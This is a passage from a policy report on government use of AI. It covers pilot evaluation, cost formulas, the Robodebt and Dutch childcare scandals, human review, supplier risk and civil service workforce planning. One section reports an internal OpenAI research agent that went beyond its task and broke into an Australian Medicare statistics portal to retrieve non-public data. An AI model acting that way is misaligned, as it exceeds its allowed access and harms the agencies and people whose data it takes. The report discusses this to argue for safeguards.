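Some of the more promising uses lie outside general office software. Justice Transcribe, a tool built for Britain's Ministry of Justice, records probation meetings and drafts the notes, so that officers can focus on the person they are meeting. Bowie reports that it summarised more than 150,000 meetings and saved over 25,000 hours between October 2025 and February 2026. That is about 10 minutes a meeting, which is believable for a task that officers do many times a week. At £30 an hour, the time saved would be worth £750,000, before subtracting the cost of the tool. The ministry could test the tool's effects by comparing caseloads and the accuracy of notes between offices that received it early and those that received it late.

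Sorting responses to public consultations is another high-volume job. The British government's Consult tool groups them by theme, and the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* repeats the government's claim that it works a thousand times faster than human analysts. A department also needs to know whether the tool sorts responses as well as its analysts do, and analysts often disagree with each other.

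Suppose a department uses an AI tool to sort 10,000 consultation responses. Two analysts could separately sort the same random 400, and the department could compare their results with the tool's. If the analysts agree with each other on 80 per cent of responses and with the tool on 78 per cent, the tool agrees with an analyst about as often as a colleague would. If they agree with the tool on only 60 per cent, the department would have a reason to change the tool or stop using it.

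An AI tool that sorts consultation responses accurately on average could still miss an important one. For example, one hospital might point out that a proposed rule would make a common treatment illegal, and the tool might file this under "general concerns". Officials should search separately for rare but important points, and should themselves read the replies from organisations that would have to carry out the policy. They should also expect more responses, because AI makes it easy for campaigners to generate thousands that are worded differently.

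### What a saved minute is worth

An official who saves 25 minutes a day over 220 working days saves about 92 hours a year. At £30 an hour for pay and other employment costs, that time is worth £2,750. If only a fifth of it becomes useful work, the gain is £550. The next table subtracts three costs. The licence cost is the British list price quoted by Verdict, and the amounts for the other two are invented.

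| Item | Value per official per year |
|---|---|
| Useful work gained | £550 |
| Copilot licence | −£277 |
| Extra checking, 2 minutes a day | −£220 |
| Training, 2 hours | −£60 |
| Net result | −£7 |

The general formula is:

net value = (*u* × *m* − *c*) × *d* × *w* / 60 − *f*

Here *m* is the minutes saved each day, *u* the share of those minutes that becomes useful work, *c* the minutes of extra checking each day, *d* the working days, *w* the hourly cost of staff, and *f* the fixed costs of licences and training. If officials already subtracted checking time when they estimated their savings, *c* should be zero to avoid counting it twice.

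With these numbers, the tool breaks even when just over 20 per cent of the saved time becomes useful work. At 50 per cent, the net gain would be £818 per official. Halving the licence price would add only £139, so managers should focus more on how officials use the saved time than on getting a discount from the supplier.

Even a positive result usually means extra capacity rather than cash. In an office of 1,000 people, a fifth of the saved time is about 18,300 hours, roughly the work of 11 full-time staff. The office could use that time to process more cases or to leave 11 posts vacant, but it cannot count both as benefits. Gavin Sneddon, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, told Verdict that time saved "only becomes a saving" when a restructuring makes people redundant. Leaving posts empty as people retire would also save money, though more slowly.

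The share of saved time that is put to use is likely to be much higher where work is waiting in a queue. A policy adviser who gains 25 minutes scattered between meetings may do nothing measurable with them, but a tax official who finishes a letter two minutes early can start the next one. Saving two minutes on each of 40,000 letters a month frees about 1,330 hours, worth £40,000. This is a good reason to start with a few busy processes before buying an AI assistant for everyone. The hours saved would also help if claims suddenly rose.

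### From a pilot to ordinary use

A successful pilot can still fail when the office tries to extend it. Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, described one AI tool that would have required changes to several connected systems before it could go live. Nobody could say what those changes would break, how long they would take or who owned the risk. Old computer systems that are hard to change, known as legacy systems, are a common cause of this problem, and the National Audit Office considers fixing them more important than building AI on top of them. A pilot should therefore use the office's real records and systems as early as possible, even if this makes the first results less impressive.

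Governments disagree more about the order of work than about this. Jack Perschke, who runs an AI company that sells to the public sector, told Bowie that departments should first build shared infrastructure to connect agents, check their output and log what they do, so that each new use is quick and cheap to add. Perschke has a commercial interest in this advice, but the complaint about paying for the same infrastructure many times over is reasonable. However, a department could spend three years on a platform before learning whether staff need it. Departments would limit that risk by testing AI on two or three high-volume tasks first, then building the shared parts those tasks turn out to need.

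Pilots also linger because nobody agreed on their purpose. The Tony Blair Institute generally favours AI, but its *Delivering AI Impact* (2026) criticises governments for running many pilots without clear objectives. Each pilot should have an end date, an official with the authority to close it, and a budget that pays for either expansion or removal.

A tool still needs testing after its use is extended, because suppliers replace their models several times a year and the version that passed the trial may be gone within months. The tax office could keep a marked set of 2,000 old letters and run every new version on it before staff use it, then continue to have staff answer a small random share of new letters without the tool. This would slow the work slightly, but the office would notice if the tool got worse, and would still have people who can answer letters themselves.

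## Safeguards when AI enters public services

A trial can show that an AI tool answers letters well. To turn the tool into a dependable service, an office also needs accurate records, a contract it can enforce, the legal power to make the decisions, and a way for people to get mistakes corrected.

| Step | The choice | A sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data and legacy systems | Repair the old system first, or connect AI to it as it is | Staff retype records from one system into another |
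| Buying | Buy a finished product, or parts that the office can inspect and replace | The supplier changes the model without warning |
| Legal authority | Act under existing law, or ask parliament for a new power | Legal advice stays in draft |
| Human review | Check every decision, or mainly those that could do serious harm | Reviewers approve nearly everything within two minutes |
| Explanation and appeal | Make people prove a decision wrong, or make the office prove it right | Tribunals keep rejecting a kind of decision that the office keeps making |
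| Monitoring | Rely on the supplier's records, or keep separate ones | The number of logged decisions drops and nobody asks why |
| Switching supplier | Pay for a tested alternative, or accept interruptions | Nobody knows how long a switch would take |

### Old systems and private data

If a benefits office copies employment records from an old system only once a night, an AI agent can refuse a claim from someone who lost their job earlier that day because the copy still lists their wages. Governments have many such old systems. The British government's *State of Digital Government Review* estimated in January 2025 that 28 per cent of central government's systems were legacy systems, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. The National Audit Office counted at least 228 of them that month and found that the government did not know how vulnerable they were to attack. Parliament's Public Accounts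 Committee reported in March 2025 that 21 of the 72 riskiest still had no funding for repairs.

The United States is in a similar position. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported that federal agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten critical systems it singled out in 2019. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80 per cent of it on running and maintaining existing systems.

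Waiting until every old system is gone could delay useful AI by a decade. An office can instead give AI read-only access, so that it cannot damage the records, and start repairs with the few records that payments depend on. Régis and colleagues point to X-Road, an Estonian-led system that twenty countries use to exchange data between agencies while each agency keeps its own database.

Private data can also leak before an office has officially adopted an AI tool. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in Britain's public sector, and heard that council staff were secretly pasting case notes into ChatGPT. National guidance had already told civil servants never to do this with personal data. One interviewee estimated that well over a thousand council users went to ChatGPT each month.

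In the Australian state of Victoria, nearly 900 staff of the department responsible for child protection opened ChatGPT in the second half of 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Reportedly Introduces Errors in Critical Child Protection Court Report*. One worker reportedly used it to draft a court report that contained errors and understated the risks to a child. Staff use such tools to save time, so giving them an approved tool that keeps data under the government's control would probably work better than another warning.

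### Buying tools and advice

Lyu and colleagues report that Microsoft has won contracts worth over £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the second-largest supplier. An interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because suppliers may be slow to act on their feedback. A single council has little power to change this. Régis and colleagues recommend that governments buy jointly, as they have with vaccines, to win rights that a supplier would refuse to one customer. The most useful are the rights to audit the system, test each new version before it goes live, and take the office's data elsewhere in a usable form.

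Advisers hired by governments may also use AI. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers for breaking benefit rules. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court case about Robodebt, the failed debt scheme described below. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

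An outsider caught these errors only because the department published the report. A buyer can do a similar check before paying. If one in ten references is false, a buyer who looks up 20 at random has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one of the false ones.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

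A cook might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and truthfully report no earnings while on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The scheme would spread the yearly total of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then count A$13,000 as undeclared earnings and calculate a debt. The cook would have to disprove it with payslips that could be several years old.

Officials used to investigate about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves. At its height, Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. The government unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 paid a total of A$751 million. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

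Officials had many chances to stop the scheme. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful unless Parliament changed the law, but the 2015 proposal to Cabinet left this out. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal, which kept the rulings out of the tribunal's published decisions, and the scheme continued. An outside law firm also concluded in 2018 that averaging was unlawful, but officials left its advice in draft. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion in 2019 and a claimant, Deanna Amato, took her case to the Federal Court.

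The government had to repay the money, cancel the remaining debts and add A$112 million in compensation. The scheme was meant to save billions, but the royal commission put its net cost at about A$565 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid most of parents' childcare costs, and the parents had to pay the rest. For years the authority made parents return the whole year's benefit if they could not prove that they had paid their full share. A mother who received €12,000 and could document only €1,800 of her €2,000 share would have to return all €12,000, 60 times the missing €200. If officials also judged that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, she would lose the right to an ordinary repayment plan.

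The Dutch tax authority chose some of the families to investigate using a risk-scoring model, and one of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator later found this discriminatory. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom lost savings, homes or jobs.

Officials believed that the law left them no discretion, and the country's highest administrative court agreed with them until October 2019. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. The national ombudsman also criticised the authority that year, but the policy did not change. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned a month later. It had first set aside €500 million for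 compensation, but official estimates of the cost have since passed €7 billion, partly because officials have had to examine tens of thousands of cases individually.

### What carries over to modern AI

Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families even if clerks had applied it by hand. Modern AI might have helped, for example by reading payslips and noticing when a job ended, but it would not have made unlawful debts lawful.

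The lessons about law and power therefore still apply in full. An office should have final written legal advice before launch and publish it. It should not demand money until it has its own evidence. If a tribunal rules against a type of decision, a named official should have to appeal or suspend those decisions within a few weeks. Both governments could also have tested their rule on a few hundred cases by having staff establish what each family had actually earned or paid.

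The lessons about finding errors only partly apply to AI models. Averaging went wrong in the same way every time, so one good test case could expose the error. An AI model may handle one claim correctly and get a nearly identical one wrong, so an office has to keep checking random samples. The model can also give a fluent explanation that does not match how it reached its answer.

### Whether a human reviewer is a real safeguard

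Ministries often promise that a person will make the final decision. Spanish police use an algorithm to score the danger that a woman faces from a violent partner, and Régis and colleagues report that officers followed the score in 95 per cent of cases. That figure suggests over-reliance but can't prove it alone, because officers should agree with a score that is nearly always right. The value of human review depends on how often officers notice when the score is wrong.

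Experiments can measure how much wrong AI suggestions mislead the people who review them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced readers were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

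Michigan's unemployment office used software that wrongly accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later found errors in about 85 per cent of the accusations the software made alone and about 44 per cent of those involving staff. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the comparison is rough. Human involvement may well have helped, but a 44 per cent error rate is still too high to justify accusing people of fraud.

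Some evidence is more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found that Dutch civil servants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But they ran the experiment soon after the childcare scandal, when officials had good reason to be wary of algorithms.

How well human review works as a safeguard depends largely on workload. If AI recommends decisions on 2,000 claims a day and a proper check takes 12 minutes, someone who reviews for six hours a day can check 30, so the office would need 67 reviewers. With only ten, each would have less than two minutes per claim, and most would soon approve whatever the AI recommended.

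Ten reviewers could still do useful work if the office chose their cases well. Suppose the AI recommends refusing or cutting payments in 200 of the claims. The reviewers could check all 200 properly, along with a random 90 of the 1,800 approvals, for a manageable total of 290. Checking some approvals matters because claimants who are overpaid may have to repay the money the following year.

Reviewers also need the authority to change a decision without asking a manager, and they should see the original records as well as the AI's summary. If several claims show the same fault, they should be able to stop the whole batch. Judging reviewers only by how many cases they complete penalizes those who take time to disagree.

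The best way to test the officials who review an AI's recommendations is to slip known mistakes into their work and remove them before they take effect. If reviewers catch 20 out of 50, the office can estimate that they miss about 60 per cent of similar errors. It should then reduce their caseload or limit what the AI may recommend.

### Explanation and appeal

Some errors will get past any reviewer, and the person affected is often the first to know. Régis and colleagues report that only 35 countries have rules that provide redress for people harmed by a government's AI. Many people also don't know that AI was involved, which is why Canada keeps a public register of government AI systems.

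A useful explanation gives the facts the office relied on, the rule it applied and how to correct a mistake. "We counted £1,400 in wages for March; if you had already left that job, send your final payslip" is more helpful than a description of the model. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein goes further by letting people make an "AI objection" without being put at a disadvantage. The objection cancels an automated decision and has an official consider the case afresh.

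Decisions can be wrong even when few people appeal. Most people who received a Robodebt demand paid at least part of it. An office should therefore contact a random sample of people who did not appeal and check their cases. It should also keep paying disputed benefits during an appeal where it can, because a family that wins after six months may already have lost its home.

### Monitoring and AI agents

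An office can't investigate an error if it has no record of what happened. In November 2025 OpenAI made a faulty software change that dropped some of its customers' audit logs, the records of activity on their accounts. The company had no alarm for a fall in the number of logs, and discovered the problem only in February 2026, when customers reported it. A government that keeps its own log of every AI decision can compare it with the supplier's log each day to check for missing records.

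Safeguards matter more for AI agents because they act as well as advise. An office should give an agent access only to the records and actions its task requires, limit what it can spend or change, and make sure staff can stop it immediately. These limits should be built into the computer systems, because an agent may pursue its task in ways nobody foresaw.

An AI agent can go far beyond its assigned task. In June 2026 OpenAI staff had an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. Early on 19 June, it then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information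 is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Agency staff opened the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email and three months after the breach occurred. Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

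The government also examined its own response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It also found that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks, but they were not designed for a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early on.

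A legal duty to report such incidents would cover any AI company, whereas a clause in a supply contract might not have helped here, because the agent was not working for the Australian government. The review recommended that the government consider such a duty, with fixed deadlines. By 10 November the government had accepted all 18 recommendations but created no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Meanwhile, any government could agree an emergency contact with each large AI company and keep someone on duty to answer.

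### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label designed to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

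The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how civilian agencies lost access to Claude within days. The federal personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which is much easier to do before a cut-off. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days.

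The Pentagon argues that armed forces must be able to rely on their tools in a war. A supplier that objects to some lawful uses might design a later version to refuse them, and tests might not reveal this because nobody fully understands how the models work. Appeals judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

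Anthropic replies that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The two bans were already in place when the Pentagon granted the company a top-secret clearance. A day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official was still negotiating and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

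The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, though the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Because the rulings concern separate laws, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was listed as ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

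Anthropic lacks remote access, which is a good reason to doubt that it could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. This is less reassuring about future versions, where the risk depends on how much the Pentagon's tests can reveal. Whoever is right, a dispute about weapons could cause a housing or tax office to lose its AI within a day.

### One supplier, several, or a public model

A technical fault can cut off access to AI services, just as a political dispute can. In July 2026 users around the world lost access to ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, according to the OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026). Governments can limit their dependence in several ways.

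| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | Cheapest to buy, test and secure | One outage, price rise or dispute can stop every service | Work that staff could do by hand for weeks |
| Several suppliers | Another model can take over | The office must test every change on each model | Large services that cannot stop, such as benefit claims |
| Open model on public computers | No company can withdraw it, and data stay in government | The government needs its own hardware and engineers, and the model is often weaker | Sensitive records and emergency cover |

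If one supplier's service is down 1 per cent of the time, an office loses about 88 hours of service a year. With two suppliers that fail independently, both would be down 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. The gain largely disappears if both models run in the same data centre, or if the office reaches both through one piece of software that can fail.

A state does not have to rely on companies for all its AI. Swiss public universities trained an open model called Apertus, which anyone can download and run, on a public supercomputer and released it in 2025. But Régis and colleagues warn that running all AI in-house could slow innovation and create new single points of failure inside government.

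For most large services, a sensible arrangement would be one main supplier, a second that has passed the same tests, and an open model that can handle the most essential tasks. The office should keep its instructions, test cases and logs in a form that works with all three. Once or twice a year, it could run a normal working day on the second supplier and time the switch.

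## Recruiting, training and redeploying civil servants

An office can switch to a backup AI supplier only if it has engineers who can test the replacement, managers who secured the right to leave the old contract, and caseworkers who notice the new model's mistakes. These groups need different preparation. The OECD's *Building an AI‑ready public workforce*, a January 2026 policy brief, similarly divides public employees into digital and data professionals, leaders and general employees. It finds that most public bodies have no structured way to identify the AI skills they need.

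### What training has achieved

Specialists build AI tools, connect them to government records and test them. Britain wants digital staff to grow from 5 to 10 per cent of the civil service by 2030, according to a summary of parliamentary correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026). The civil service had the equivalent of 524,000 full-time staff in March (Markson, 2026, *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000*), so the target means finding about 26,000 more specialists. The government's TechTrack apprenticeships aim to train 2,000, less than a tenth of that number.

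The rest would have to come from retraining and outside hiring. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) found that the digital and data profession grew by 13.5 per cent between 2024 and 2025. At that pace it would double in about five and a half years, so the target may be achievable. But the profession includes web designers and network engineers, and few of them can judge whether a language model is safe to use on benefit claims.

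Managers who buy AI need to know enough to question a supplier. Ireland's Institute of Public Administration teaches an in-person masterclass for senior leaders, and Britain offers an online course on the business value of AI. The OECD describes what these courses cover but gives no evidence that they help managers buy better systems. A government could test this by giving managers fictional sales pitches before the course and six months after it, and counting how many planted flaws they spot, such as a contract that lets the supplier change the model without notice.

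Most other staff get a short online course. Estonia has an e-learning module called the "ABC of AI", and France's health insurance fund offers one that takes an hour. By contrast, Austria's Federal Administrative Academy awards a certificate to people who complete eight days of training on AI, digital or data topics within three years. Cost explains much of the difference. If staff time costs £30 an hour, a one-hour course for all 524,000 British civil servants would cost about £16 million, and eight days would cost about £930 million.

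The OECD concludes that trainer-led courses work better than self-paced ones, and that training should include practical tasks from people's own jobs. The advice is sensible, but it draws on a British review of management training, so the evidence for AI courses is indirect. Governments mostly publish attendance figures. Britain's Get Tech Certified scheme had 10,000 learners and awarded 1,132 certificates in its first three months, but these figures do not show whether the training changed how anyone works. To test a course's effect, an office with too few places could allocate them by lottery, then compare how many errors deliberately inserted into AI output are caught by staff who got a place and staff who did not.

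Staff can also learn by experimenting. Helsinki's city government, which employs 38,600 people, runs a competition that gives €10,000 to each winning proposal for an experiment with AI or new ways of working. The city has supported 65 experiments so far and publishes the lessons so that other teams can avoid repeating the failures.

### What British managers say about AI at work

Otto and Donaghy (2026) surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a union for public-service managers and professionals, in August and September 2025 for *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, a report published by the Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated to the Labour Party. Of these members, 63 per cent said they had used AI. Among those who had come across it at work, nine-tenths mentioned only basic, personal uses, such as summarising documents. Only 27 per cent had tried to use it to improve how their team worked, and 18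 per cent had seen colleagues adopt the result.

Two-thirds of respondents (66 per cent) wanted more say in how their department adopts AI, but only 29 per cent had been consulted about AI tools. Even if everyone who had been consulted also wanted more say, at least 37 per cent of respondents wanted it and had not been consulted.

The FDA supported the project, and one of the two writers was an intern there. The Fabian Society calls the work editorially independent, but the report recommends that the government consult staff through unions, which would give unions more influence. Every respondent was a union member who chose to answer, and people with strong views on AI had more reason to reply, so the 66 per cent is a poor estimate for the whole civil service. The favourable answers are harder to attribute to union interests. For example, 62 per cent expected AI to improve how their department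 serves the public, and 17 per cent did not.

Among respondents who had not used AI to improve their team's work, 36 per cent cited a lack of technical skills, 36 per cent worried about risks to the public, and 13 per cent feared for their own jobs. Junior staff might well answer differently, because their work is easier to automate. Only 27 per cent of all respondents said their employer had helped them develop the AI skills they needed. Managers who want AI to do more than write summaries should probably start with training and clear rules, and ask the staff who handle cases which steps waste their time.

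### Competing for specialists

Governments can rarely match what AI companies pay, but they can narrow the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known case. In June 2023, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the taskforce that became the institute, its parent department had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff. Several of its leaders came from AI companies, including Jade Leung from OpenAI.

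The institute's job adverts in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. About half of the £145,000 was an allowance added to an ordinary civil service salary, so the government could pay scarce specialists more without raising everyone else's pay. Some specialists earn more than the senior officials they advise, which can be awkward. Senior civil servants' pay is 24 per cent lower in real terms than in 2010, according to the Institute for Government.

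AI companies can still offer several times as much, often partly in shares. The AI Security Institute also attracts people by offering early access to unreleased models and a chance to influence national policy. A benefits department hiring someone to connect AI to a 30-year-old payment system has less to offer besides salary, so it would probably need to pay more for equally good people.

Higher pay can save money if it helps departments replace temporary workers with permanent staff. Beyond the Vote reports that 36 organisations have adopted a special pay framework for digital staff, which could save £105.5 million a year if departments used it this way. The National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026) also supports employing digital staff directly, because large technology companies often know far more than the officials negotiating with them.

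Speed matters as much as pay when a candidate has another offer. If a company decides in three weeks and a ministry takes five months, the ministry will mostly be left with candidates who have no other offers. To hire faster, it could run one competition for several departments and start security checks while interviews continue. It could also set a practical test, such as finding the faults in an AI system's results. The Institute for Government wants to replace the present British system, which assesses candidates partly on "behaviours" such as "Seeing the Big Picture".

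Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, make the pay gap easier to accept. France's beta.gouv.fr and the US Presidential Innovation Fellows programme similarly bring people in for limited technology projects. Because these people leave, each should work alongside a permanent official who can take over. Anyone on loan from an AI company should not take part in testing that company's models or in choosing between it and its rivals.

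### Cut first, wait for people to leave, or move them

In October 2026 the Dutch government announced plans to cut about 25,000 civil service posts, roughly 15 per cent, with the help of AI. Some ministries and agencies could lose up to 60 per cent of their staff. The government expects to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). That is €140,000 per post, more than most civil servants cost, so the total presumably includes other savings.

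Suppose a department employs 10,000 people at £50,000 each, and AI does none of their work in the first year, a tenth in the second and a fifth from the third. The department could dismiss 2,000 people immediately, leave up to 700 posts a year empty from the second year as people leave, or keep everyone and move spare staff to services with backlogs. The figure of 700 matches the 7 per cent of British civil servants who leave each year. Redundancy would cost £58,000 a person, based on the National Audit Office's estimate that 8,586 planned British exits would cost over £500 million.

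| Choice | Net saving over four years | Work left undone | Spare staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss 2,000 people now | £284 million | 3,000 staff-years | None |
| Leave posts empty from year two | £205 million | None | 900 staff-years |
| Keep everyone and redeploy | None | None | 5,000 staff-years |

Cutting posts first saves the most cash, but paying people to clear the backlog would cost £150 million and reduce the saving to £134 million. If AI never became able to do the work, the department that cut first would fall behind by another 2,000 staff-years every year (a staff-year is one person's work for a year). The department that waited could refill its posts.

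Even if AI could do a fifth of the work from the first day, not filling vacancies from then on would save £305 million, more than redundancies would. A redundancy payment equals about 14 months of a person's cost, so it saves money only if the post would otherwise have stayed filled for longer than that. Redundancies therefore make more sense for very deep cuts, such as the 60 per cent that some Dutch bodies face, or when a whole function disappears.

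One argument for cutting staff early is that managers who keep all their staff are under little pressure to redesign the work, and new tasks soon fill the spare time. Dutch government headcount grew by 41 per cent between 2018 and 2025, and Britain's civil service has grown every year since 2016, so ministers who wait for savings to appear may wait a long time. But The Straits Times reports that Marieke Blom, chief economist at the Dutch bank ING, said hiring also increased after earlier Dutch cuts.

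#### The American cuts of 2025

About 300,000 US federal employees left their jobs in 2025, after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) set out to shrink the workforce. The administration offered most staff several months' pay to resign, and dismissed thousands of recent hires because they had fewer legal protections. Neither method selected people whose work AI could do. Experienced staff with good prospects elsewhere could take the money, and the recent hires who were dismissed included technologists. The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons dismissed staff in February 2025 and tried to call most of them back within days.

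Otto and Donaghy cite an estimate that DOGE had cost taxpayers at least $21.7 billion. The estimate comes from the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat and a critic of the cuts, and it doesn't show that the cuts lost money overall. If each departure saved $120,000 a year, 300,000 departures would save $36 billion a year before any rehiring. The work the government can no longer do matters more, but its value is much harder to estimate in dollars.

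Losing experienced people is especially dangerous when a department relies on old computer systems. If only one official knows why a pension program skips certain records every April, that official's departure could stop payments or delay the system's replacement by months. A department should identify such people before offering anyone money to leave, and have them train a successor and help test any AI that will take over the work. The Institute for Government points out that Britain's cuts of 2010–15 left some departments without skills they needed almost immediately for Brexit.

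#### Limiting budgets instead of staff numbers

Britain has limited administration budgets rather than setting a target for staff numbers. *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates* (Markson, 2026) reports that departments agreed in 2025 to cut these budgets by 16 per cent by 2029–30. The Institute for Government supports this approach, which it calls "pounds not people". A manager facing a headcount cap might replace a £70,000 employee with a £130,000 contractor who doesn't count towards the cap. A budget limit would discourage this because the contractor would use up more of the budget.

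A budget limit does not guarantee a smaller civil service. Staffing in March 2026 was the highest since 2005. Some of the growth was deliberate, as when the tax authority added 4,570 people in 2025, largely to check that taxpayers pay what they owe. Such staff can bring in more money than they cost. But the Institute for Government estimates that the civil service would have to shrink by 29,000 to 40,000 people by 2029–30 to meet the savings targets.

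Turnover could achieve most or all of that. About 38,600 people left the civil service in 2024–25. If departments replaced three out of four leavers, staff numbers would fall by nearly 10,000 a year. The Scottish Government plans to leave some posts empty, including leadership posts, according to Civil Service World's *Scottish Government* (2026). But departments don't choose who leaves, so one may lose its best data engineer while an office whose work AI now does keeps all its staff.

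Somebody therefore has to decide which posts to refill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Service* (2026), the government first promised a strategic workforce plan for summer 2025, but in April 2026 a minister was still promising it for "this year". The National Audit Office reports that the head of the civil service told MPs in June that workforce plans did not sufficiently reflect how AI would change the service.

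#### Moving staff to backlogs

Redeployment suits services where demand is rising, and AI may increase that demand. Researchers including Chris Schmitz of Berlin's Hertie School documented 84 cases in 11 countries of what they call "agentic flooding", a surge in complaints, court claims and other requests that people make with AI's help. If job losses also rose, benefit offices would need more staff at the same time as other departments were cutting staff.

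Governments can move money faster than staff, who need time to learn a new job. British planners assumed that new police recruits would be half as effective as experienced officers in their first year and fully effective by their third, and the National Audit Office thought even that was optimistic. If a benefits department receives 1,000 officials who work at half speed in their first year, and 200 of its own staff spend half their time training them, it gains the equivalent of 400 experienced staff that year. Officials who might move in an emergency should therefore train beforehand and handle real cases for a week or two each year.

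The tax authority's digital academy already retrains staff whose old roles disappear. A promise to offer such training before any redundancy could also make AI easier to introduce, because staff have little reason to help improve a tool they expect to lose their jobs to. In October 2026 the Public and Commercial Services Union was preparing to ballot about 170,000 members on strike action, and its demands included guarantees against compulsory redundancy (Kaye, 2026, *The Re:View 16 October 2026*).

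For most departments, the best course is to limit budgets, fill fewer vacancies once an AI tool has been shown to work, and move some of the spare staff to work on backlogs. Ministers who want savings sooner could cut contractors first, if permanent staff have learned to do the contractors' work.

### Where senior officials will come from

A senior official who decides whether a benefit rule is workable may have learned to judge this by handling hundreds of claims twenty years earlier. If AI handles the simple claims, new recruits lose that practice. The National Audit Office says automation risks giving staff, especially recent recruits, fewer chances to learn on the job.

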